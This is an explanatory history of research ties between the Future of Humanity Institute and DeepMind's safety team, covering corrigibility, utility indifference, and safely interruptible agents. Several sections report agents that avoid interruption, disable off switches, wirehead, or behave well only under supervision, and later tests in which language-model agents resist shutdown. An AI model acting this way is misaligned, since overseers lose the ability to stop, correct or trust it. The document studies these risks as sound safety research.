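# Research ties between the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind's safety team

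## FHI and DeepMind before they worked together, 2005 to 2015

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre in the philosophy faculty of the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. From 2016, researchers at FHI and DeepMind worked together on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. They wrote papers, ran seminars and shared appointments, and several of the Oxford researchers later took jobs at DeepMind or a competitor.

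By 2016, people at FHI and DeepMind had been writing about dangerous AI for years, and some of them had met.

### The Oxford institute and its turn to AI

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and then philanthropist. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A small part of it paid for the first three years of Bostrom's institute. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the support from Martin's school at Oxford at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Anders Sandberg was one of Bostrom's first hires, and in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

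Their main subject at first was human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human bodies and minds. The first large project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of improving cognition. Sandberg says that money shaped this agenda, and that the staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were "academically legible". They also studied catastrophes that could end human civilisation or the human species. In 2008 FHI held a conference on such risks, and a book of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out the same year. AI was one topic among several. The speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

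The institute changed direction around 2010. Bostrom had started a book on existential risks in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest. Meanwhile, according to Sandberg, Bostrom's colleagues wound down most of their work on enhancement because they concluded it was likely to matter less over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. Funding probably contributed to the change as well. In 2011 the institute secured a second round from the Martin School, worth £1.2 million over 2012 to 2014, for research on long-range technological change, a topic that suited AI far better than the ethics of enhancement.

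In January 2011 FHI held the Winter Intelligence Conference, its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among participants. A commenter in the forum thread *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference* copied a passage from the conference report that summarizes several of the talks. Moshe Looks of Google described how very large data sets might lead to a statistical kind of intelligence, unlike the traditional picture of AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, spoke on what theoretical computer science might contribute to ideas of intelligence and creativity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the foresight that safe AI would require. Hassabis, who headed the months-old DeepMind, also gave a talk.

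FHI then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Armstrong had already written a technical report for the institute in 2010 on "utility indifference", the idea of building an AI that does not care about certain facts. In 2012 he, Sandberg and Bostrom published a study of "oracle" AIs, systems that their operators would keep isolated and use only to answer questions. Bostrom and Armstrong also worked out two general claims that run through much of the later literature. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and continuing to operate.

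Both claims reached a wide public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a bestseller that had begun as a chapter. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Ough quotes Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, calling it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI.

Nearly all of this history comes from people who liked the institute. Sandberg warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough is an outside journalist who reports plenty of criticism, but he relies on Sandberg for parts of the early story, and his magazine receives money from the foundation that later became FHI's largest donor. The dates and sums are probably accurate, but the claim that FHI reliably spotted important topics early deserves more caution because it is the institute's own view of its method.

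### What DeepMind's founders thought about risk

The best evidence for early concern inside DeepMind is Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). Legg wrote it under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, and submitted it two years before DeepMind existed. Most of the thesis is mathematics, but the last chapter ends with a section on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.

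Legg argued there that the first machine with true general intelligence would soon lead to much more powerful ones, and that the consequences of being surpassed are hard to imagine, since humans dominate the Earth through their intelligence. Nobody could say when this would happen, but if the effects would be profound and there was at least a small chance of it in the foreseeable future, it was "only prudent to try to prepare for this in advance". Legg thought that waiting for clear signs would leave too little time, because moral and social thinking moves slowly, as it did in the centuries of debate over gender and racial equality. He called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on the problem. His list of notable people who had spoken or written about the dangers included Nick Bostrom, "director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford", which shows that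 one of DeepMind's founders knew of FHI by 2008.

After his thesis, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. The Lecture List, a directory of public talks, has the outline of a lecture he gave while he worked there. The outline starts with definitions of intelligence and ends with the same question as the thesis.

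He still spoke openly about AI risk after founding a company. In a 2011 interview on the web forum LessWrong, as TIME recounts, he gave a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2028. He also ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, he said it might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had a good estimate. TIME also reports that he recalled bringing up the arrival of such AI and its risks in conversation to see how people reacted, and that many found the subject "completely bonkers".

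Legg was worried about AI, but one of his answers in a 2011 interview fits less well with FHI's approach. He doubted how far philosophy could get on its own. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it, he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers did not agree on what intelligence was and did not know how a human-level system would work. He said some theoretical questions could usefully be tackled, but abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of the system would be very shaky.

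There is less evidence about Hassabis. MIT CSAIL's *CBMM Special Seminar* says he was a child chess prodigy who wrote the game *Theme Park* at 17, ran a games company, and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. His talk at the 2011 conference shows that he knew the Oxford group and was willing to appear on a programme with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but not what he believed about the danger. UCL ELLIS's *General Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the notice for a lecture he gave in London, advertises "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and doesn't mention risk, which is unsurprising in a seminar notice. Ough writes that Hassabis was visiting FHI's offices by the middle of the decade.

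Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 was its largest European acquisition, according to the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (2016), which announced a lecture by Hassabis. News reports said that Google had agreed to set up an internal ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. If so, the founders cared enough about misuse to bargain over it. But Google did not say publicly who sat on the board, so it is hard to judge how much the promise meant.

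Such concern was unusual among people who built AI. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, asked the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn what the Singularity Institute had achieved. Tallinn replied that its main contribution was pointing out that the problem existed, and that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, edited transcript).

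### Reinforcement learning in brief

Legg's thesis, DeepMind's early systems and most of the later joint papers with FHI are based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error. At every step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. The designers normally write the reward function, which is the rule that assigns these numbers to what happens. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action, given what it has seen so far. Legg gives the example of an agent in a maze whose policy is to turn left at every intersection.

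The aim is a high total over time, so an agent may have to give up a reward now for a larger one later. Designers usually make late rewards count for less, by choosing a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplying by it once for each step of delay. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect on this reckoning:

value = expected total of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on.

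Suppose a cleaning robot stands at a fork in a corridor. If it turns left, it gets a reward of 5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. If it turns right, it gets nothing for two steps and then 8. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 5 and right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8 = 6.48, so the robot should turn right. With γ = 0.5, later rewards count for much less, so right is worth only 2 and the robot should turn left. If γ is 0.9 but a door on the right is locked three times out of ten, in which case the robot gets nothing, the expected value of turning right drops to 0.7 × 6.48, or about 4.5, and left is again the better choice.

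A real agent has to estimate these figures from the rewards it receives, which means sometimes trying the corridor that looks worse. The calculation also doesn't include what the designers intended. If the robot could earn the 8 by covering its dirt sensor instead of cleaning, covering the sensor would have the same value as cleaning.

### The researchers around Marcus Hutter

In the late 1990s, Hutter mathematically defined an ideal reinforcement learner, which he called AIXI. AIXI starts with every environment a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, discards those its experience contradicts, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward across the rest. No computer can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computation.

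Leike's 2015 lecture slides, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give an environment whose shortest description is K bits long the weight 2⁻ᴷ, so one that takes ten bits to describe counts for twice as much as one that takes eleven. Legg and Hutter used such weights to define an agent's intelligence as the weighted sum of the values its policy achieves in each environment, with simple environments counting most. AIXI is by construction the most intelligent agent possible under this definition.

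Legg acknowledged that by 2008 no attempt to scale down Hutter's theory had produced practical algorithms in general use. He wrote that its main use so far was as a tool for studying the properties of superintelligent machines mathematically. People worried about such machines would want a tool like that. FHI's philosophers could argue that a very capable agent might behave badly, and a definition like Hutter's would let someone try to prove it. Legg mentioned that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the Singularity Institute, was examining whether the theory could be used to study safety.

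In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist in Paris who later joined DeepMind, showed that some advanced agents would take direct control of their own inputs, if they could, to maximise their rewards. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits in their own brains. One type of agent, which seeks knowledge instead of reward, did not wirehead. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser 2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that a reward is easy to fake, but an agent cannot give itself new knowledge because it already knows whatever it would give itself.

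Orseau himself pointed out that the proof held only for deterministic environments, which involve no chance. In a random environment, the agent may mistake noise for information and watch television static forever. Orseau was then finishing a paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore that fixed this problem.

Orseau and Ring also questioned the standard assumption that an agent's decision process sits outside its environment and can't be altered by it. An AI program runs on a computer in the world, where other people can change its code or memory. When Orseau and Ring let the environment read and rewrite the agent's record of its past, they found that the agent would generally have difficulty noticing the changes. Fixed, predictable policies were also no longer reliably the best, although they are for AIXI. Orseau expected future AI systems to face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification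 attempts".

Five people who later worked on safety at DeepMind or with its safety team had ties to Hutter, most of them close. Legg was his doctoral student, as were Lattimore, Jan Leike and, a few years after Lattimore, Tom Everitt, all three in Canberra. Leike thanks Hutter as his supervisor at the start of Leike (2016), his thesis at the Australian National University. Orseau was an outside colleague. Legg thanked him in 2008 for exchanges that had helped his thesis, and Orseau wrote the 2013 paper with Hutter and Lattimore. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus* lists papers by Everitt and Hutter from 2017 and 2018, including a review of the literature on the safety of general AI. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists a 2017 paper that Everitt wrote with Legg and Orseau about agents whose reward signal is corrupted.

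By 2017 much of this circle worked at DeepMind. That year Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter published *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts on it for a while. The paper's title page lists DeepMind as the address for the first three authors and Canberra for Hutter. Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*.

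A researcher could come to DeepMind from Lugano, Canberra or Paris with a developed interest in reward tampering and never have dealt with FHI. Orseau's work with Ring shows that this interest existed by 2011. A safety paper from DeepMind is therefore not, by itself, evidence of FHI's influence.

Still, the two circles overlapped. Schmidhuber, who spoke at FHI's 2011 conference, had sat on Legg's thesis committee. The Singularity Institute, whose work Legg recommended in his thesis, supplied a speaker for both of FHI's early conferences on risk and later published the interview with Orseau. Leike belonged to both groups at once. He gave FHI as a second affiliation on the Thompson sampling paper, and Aslanides (2017), a thesis written in Canberra during 2016, lists Hutter and Leike as supervisors, with Leike at FHI. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter then wrote *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*,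 a survey of algorithms descended from AIXI, which lists both Oxford and Canberra under its title.

### Puerto Rico and the first large grants

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, and FHI took part. The organisers awarded research grants later that year, and FHI reported that its researchers received $1.8 million. This was then worth about £1.2 million, close to what the Martin School had given the institute over its first seven years. Ough writes that Musk also donated to FHI, and describes his donation as the first major funding for work on AI safety.

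Despite the grants, many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Sandberg writes that FHI responded by having its members attend AI conferences regularly and publish there, where computer scientists would review their work.

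## The 2016 paper on safely interruptible agents

In June 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau, who had left Paris for DeepMind, presented a joint paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in New York. They asked how people can repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

The paper's example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. These rewards match the designers' priorities, since they care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. Ignoring the step spent going out, trying to fetch a box earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside.

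Orseau's earlier work on wireheading dealt with agents that corrupt their own reward. In the robot example, the reward function is correct and the robot does not tamper with it. The interventions have changed the task, and the robot has learned the changed task well.

In Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), Armstrong warned that naive remedies, such as deleting the rainy trips from the robot's training data, "change the behaviour of the agent in unfortunate ways". If the operator stops a robot every time it skids on a certain ramp, and the programmers delete those episodes, the remaining data will include no skids on that ramp.

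### Utility indifference and corrigibility

Armstrong had been working on a related problem for six years. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives are uncertain and a person ready to destroy it with explosives at the first hint of defection. This gives little protection against a clever AI, which would first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. It might still defect, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler.

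To do this he altered the AI's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of the world. Let X be a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, that almost certainly sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. Worlds in which X is 0 keep their utility. For worlds in which X is 1, the rule is:

new utility = old utility − (expected old utility if X = 1) + (expected old utility if X = 0)

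Both expectations are for worlds that share the same history up to X. If the AI expects a utility of 10 when X is 0 and 2 when X is 1, the adjustment adds 8 to every world where X is 1, so the AI expects 10 either way. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before X then do not depend on how likely the explosion is. He also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the arrangement, for example by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never takes place.

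Five years later, in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), Armstrong and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) placed this idea within a larger problem they called corrigibility. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It also does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and ensures that any new agents it builds are corrigible. They argued that, by default, instrumental convergence would give a capable agent reasons to do the opposite, including a reason to protect its current goal from change.

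They did not think penalties for bad behaviour would solve this. An agent that loses utility for deceiving its programmers still gains from misleading them in some way that the definition of deception doesn't cover, so it has a reason to search for one. The aim should be a system that has no incentive to mislead them.

As a small test case they took an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its utility function:

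- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They then tried a version of utility indifference. Write U_N for the normal utility function and U_S for one that rewards shutting down:

utility = U_N, if nobody presses the button

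utility = U_S + f, if someone does

f = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if someone does)

The correction f makes a press of the shutdown button and no press equally attractive to the agent, whatever the agent does first. The agent shuts down on command, and it will not accept even a small loss just to make a press more or less likely.

The formula fails in other ways. If the agent writes software for heavy machinery, it won't spend any effort making the machinery respond to the button, because f compensates it for anything it would lose in a shutdown. It can also gain by controlling when the button gets pressed. Suppose the agent's normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, which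 is worth 10. The correction then makes tails worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

The paper with DeepMind addressed a narrower question. In announcing it, MIRI (2016) explained that utility indifference was meant for interventions that change an agent's goals, while safe interruptibility concerns interventions in its policy, or everyday activity. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, likewise called interruptibility a subproblem of corrigibility as it appears in machine learning.

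### How Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption

An interruption scheme in the paper has three components. The initiation function I takes the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when an operator sends a remote-control signal, or when sensors show that the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the edge or standing still. A number θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of interruption at each step.

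If π is the policy that the agent would otherwise follow, its base policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h becomes:

θ · I(h) · (probability of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · (probability of a under π)

A robot working outdoors might have a base policy of picking up a box and an interruption policy of going inside. If the operator sends the signal (I = 1) and θ is 0.9, the robot goes inside with probability 0.9 and picks up the box with probability 0.1.

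This scheme treats an interruption as a change in the agent's policy. θ and I describe how likely the agent is to switch policies once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it. When a person carries the warehouse robot indoors, the robot's data show that working outside often ends in a shutdown and no reward, which looks like a fact about the world. If a signal instead makes the robot walk in by itself, the data show only that walking in earned nothing, while every box it picked up still earned a reward of 1. The signal changes which actions the robot takes but not the consequences of each action.

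θ has to stay below 1 during learning because the agent must explore. If it always obeyed in some situation, it would never try its own actions there or find out what they lead to. But operators want a button that works, so Orseau and Armstrong require θ to approach 1 in the long run. One schedule that they prove slow enough is 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the current state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, θ is 0.9 after 100 visits and 0.99 after 10,000. Another is 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. With c = 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of commands after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable at once but slows exploration. This is an awkward feature for a safety device, since an agent is most likely to do something foolish early in its training.

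The definition of safe interruptibility compares two values at each moment:

gap = value of the optimal policy from now on − value of the learned base policy from now on

Both values are calculated as if there will be no more interruptions. Both also start from the situation the interrupted agent has reached, because in a world with irreversible mistakes it would be unfair to compare it with an agent that never made them. A base policy is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes the gap between the two values vanish. The strong version requires the gap itself to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that its average over time does, so occasional lapses are allowed.

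The agent should come to act as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

### A case with two states

A small example shows why maximising reward causes problems. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 starts in state 1. Action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in state 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 and takes it to state 2, where a gives 1 again and b gives 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2 and force the agent to take b.

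Without interruptions the agent should always take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

When θ is at least 0.5, an agent that takes a still gets 1 for its first move, but its reward in state 2 averages at most 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Later rewards would add only 0.5 even if each were 1, so taking a is worth at most 1.75. Taking b forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because the agent never enters state 2 and nobody ever interrupts it.

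So the agent that collects the most reward under interruption stays in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong's test ignores future interruptions, so it compares the agent's 1.8 with the optimal 2, a gap of 0.2. More experience cannot close this gap, because the agent has correctly chosen 1.8 over 1.75. Designers would normally want a reinforcement learner to find this policy, but it is not even weakly safely interruptible. The ordinary optimal policy, which takes no account of interruptions, passes the test trivially.

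A designer could therefore train an agent without interruptions and add the button afterwards. The difficult case is an agent that people have to interrupt while it is still learning.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in s and carrying on from there. After each step both move the entry some way towards a target. If r is the reward and s′ is the next state, the targets are:

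Q-learning: r + γ × (the largest entry for s′)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the entry for s′ and the action that the agent takes next)

Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including any random exploration.

If the table for the two-state example is already correct for a world without interruptions, its entries for state 2 are 2 for a and 1 for b, because b gives no reward and the future value of 2 is discounted by half. The entries for state 1 are 2 for a and 1.9 for b. The agent takes a in state 1, receives a reward of 1 and moves to state 2, where an interruption forces it to take b.

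Q-learning looks up the largest entry for state 2, which is 2, so its target for the first move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The entry for a in state 1 does not change, since the forced action plays no part in the calculation. Sarsa looks up the action the agent actually took, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With Sarsa, frequent interruptions lower the entry for a in state 1 until it falls below the entry for b, and from then on the agent prefers to stay in state 1.

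Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change and call the result Safe Sarsa. The update uses an action drawn from the agent's base policy, one it might have taken without the interruption, instead of the action it actually took. In state 2 this would nearly always be action a, so the target goes back to 2.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need some standard conditions: finitely many states, a way for the agent to get from any state to any other, bounded rewards, and updates that shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is why θ has to rise slowly. Mathematicians had already shown that under such conditions the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values, whichever policy produced the data. The agent's own random exploration fades over time, so it ends up choosing the best action in the table, which is the optimal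 one. Ordinary Sarsa's table converges to the values of the interrupted policy instead, and the two-state example shows that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility and proved that Q-learning has it. The result required no new algorithm, since Chris Watkins and Peter Dayan's paper on Q-learning dates from 1992.

### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

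Tables of this kind suit small problems. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to know whether a far more capable agent could have the same property, so they used mathematics developed by Marcus Hutter and his collaborators. Hutter's own ideal agent, AIXI, was unsuitable because it may never come to act optimally without extra exploration, as Orseau had shown in 2013.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" discusses an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter described in 2011. The agent has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer could produce, and it follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits all its observations. It occasionally acts at random, for periods that slowly get longer.

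Orseau and Armstrong made Lattimore and Hutter's agent explore more often. At the original exploration rate, θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), reaching about 0.62 after a million steps. At the new rate, it can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), reaching about 0.93 after the same number of steps. They also stopped the agent from switching to another environment on its list between two periods of exploration, which simplified one of the proofs.

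Suppose the agent has settled on a wrong environment and keeps losing reward as a result. Then some fairly short sequence of actions would reveal the mistake. Interruptions become more common as θ rises, but the agent explores often enough that it will eventually carry out that sequence by chance without being interrupted, and so rule out the wrong environment. The environment it finally keeps must therefore lead to nearly optimal behaviour. Because exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time, the average gap goes to zero, which makes the agent safely interruptible in the weak sense.

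Orseau and Armstrong presented their safely interruptible agent as a counterexample to the worry, which they attribute to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose expected reward. The agent refutes the claim that any sufficiently capable agent must resist. But no computer could run it, and the proof covers only deterministic environments and relies on an exploration rule designed for the purpose. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that a capable system built by more practical methods would not resist shutdown.

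### What the proofs left open, and the "big red button"

"Safely Interruptible Agents" left open whether every algorithm could easily be made safely interruptible, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search adjusts the policy directly, according to how much reward it brings, instead of working out what each action is worth. It was also unclear whether θ could rise to 1 faster without breaking the guarantees.

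Scheduled interruptions pose a different problem. If someone switches a robot off every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, the robot should prepare by putting down whatever it is carrying. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again cannot do this. Orseau and Armstrong thought such cases might need "a completely different solution".

Such an agent also has no reason to keep its own button working. If the button's cable comes loose, repairing it would bring no reward that the agent takes into account. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair the cable or at least tell someone.

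Newspapers and magazines gave the paper far more attention than convergence proofs normally get, mostly because its abstract mentions a human operator pressing "the big red button". Newsweek described the work as Google's plan for an off switch, credited it to DeepMind researchers without mentioning FHI, and wrote that the methods "could one day save the world". Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A "Big Red Button" To Stop Dangerous A.I* reported that the machine "would need to be tricked" into thinking that it should stop. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* was more careful below the headline. It reported that Q-learning was already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needed a modification, and it quoted the authors' doubt about other algorithms.

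Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a button exists to override the agent's actions, and they asked what the agent learns from being overridden. Popular Science's word "tricked" is not entirely wrong, since a safely interruptible agent behaves as if something false were true when it values its future actions. But the interruption itself is a forced change of policy and doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

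### Several agents at once

In 2017, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, extended the idea to groups of agents in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They called the press description misleading because installing a kill switch "is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch being used.

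Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Both cars get more reward for driving fast and lose a little if they get too close to the car ahead. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, and Bob's car learns this from experience. It gives up a little reward to follow too closely, and both cars then drive faster. Adam's brakes still work, but he is afraid to use them when snow falls and he needs to slow down. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible by itself would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

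The 2016 definition does not extend easily to systems with several agents, because what is optimal for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced it with two requirements. Interruptions must still let the agents explore everything, and they must not affect what an agent learns from a given experience. Agents that learn by a method like Q-learning meet both requirements if they can see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own.

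The proof of this failure uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 when their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The first agent then learns that 0 rarely earns a reward. It cannot observe the second agent's interruptions, so it attributes the poor results to the environment.

El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by sending every agent a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, and having the agents discard those steps. Armstrong had warned against a similar remedy. Discarding steps works here because interruptions depend on the situation and the chosen actions, not on how the step turns out, so no particular outcome is hidden. If programmers deleted steps according to where they led, as with the skidding robot, an agent could come to believe that some states were unreachable.

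The guarantees hold only under very slow schedules, because they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They also assume that agents store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work, and noted that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into.

### Agents whose actions are modified

DeepMind returned to the subject in 2021, without FHI as a partner. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied any situation where the action carried out may differ from the one the policy chose. Examples include an interruption, a damaged motor, a safety filter, and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

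Langlois and Everitt showed that Sarsa's failure stems from the equation the algorithm solves in the long run, not from on-policy learning itself. They separated two ways of applying Sarsa when something modifies the agent's actions. "Virtual" Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, much as Safe Sarsa does, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out. Both are on-policy, but virtual Sarsa ends up with the same values as Q-learning and ignores modifications, while empirical Sarsa takes account of modifications at future steps but not at the current one. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take account of all modifications.

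They compared four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns one more point in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulator. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

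The other two environments adapt small grid worlds that DeepMind published in 2017. In one, an agent can disable its off switch before a supervisor uses it. In the other, the agent gets a small reward for drinking a bottle of whisky, but drinking it makes the agent's later moves erratic.

| Algorithm | Choice between simulation and reality | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
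| Q-learning | Reality; cheats in both, so the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality; cheats in both, so the supervisor stops it | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation, and cheats there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality; behaves well in simulation and cheats in reality | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies, the last method in the table, try out variations of a policy and keep those that earn more reward. In the first environment, they found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt compared this to the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The agent didn't need elaborate reasoning to behave this way, because training favoured policies that passed the check. All 100 training runs for each algorithm gave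 the same results.

The experiment also partly answers the question about policy search that Orseau and Armstrong had left open. Evolution strategies are a form of policy search, and their standard form learned to disable the switch.

The whisky example shows a drawback of safe interruptibility. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do not tamper with the off switch because they ignore changes to their actions, but for the same reason they do not account for how drinking will impair them. A designer can sometimes correct this while keeping the agent safely interruptible by treating the effects of whisky as part of the environment and the supervisor's interventions as part of the agent. But the designer has to make that choice in advance for every kind of interference the agent might encounter.

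### Language-model agents and shutdown

Most agents that companies now deploy are language models that write code and operate software. By 2025 researchers were testing whether such agents comply with shutdown, and some found models that interfered with it. These tests covered a limited range of situations, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to address both problems by inserting a shutdown request into a record of an agent partway through an ordinary task and seeing how the agent responds. They tested seven models on 50 items from each of two sets of programming and command-line tasks and one collection of real sessions with developers, using six kinds of shutdown scenario and ten points within each record. No model complied fully in every scenario. The highest rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Qwen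 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, on the command-line tasks. Outside judges found the tests made from real conversations much harder to recognise as tests. Resistance thus seems uncommon, but it varies a good deal with the model and the setting, and a developer could not rule it out from a handful of trials.

The 2016 theorems do not apply to these systems. A language model does not keep a table with an entry for every situation, and it cannot try every action in every situation infinitely often. Developers commonly train such agents with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and Orseau and Armstrong had named that family of methods as doubtful. In the 2016 scheme, the interruption signal overrides the agent's choice, whereas a shutdown request in a test like that of Biyani and colleagues is a piece of text, and the model chooses how to respond to it. Orseau and Armstrong's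 proof that certain learners do not pick up a bias from past interruptions does not cover agents that can decline an interruption.

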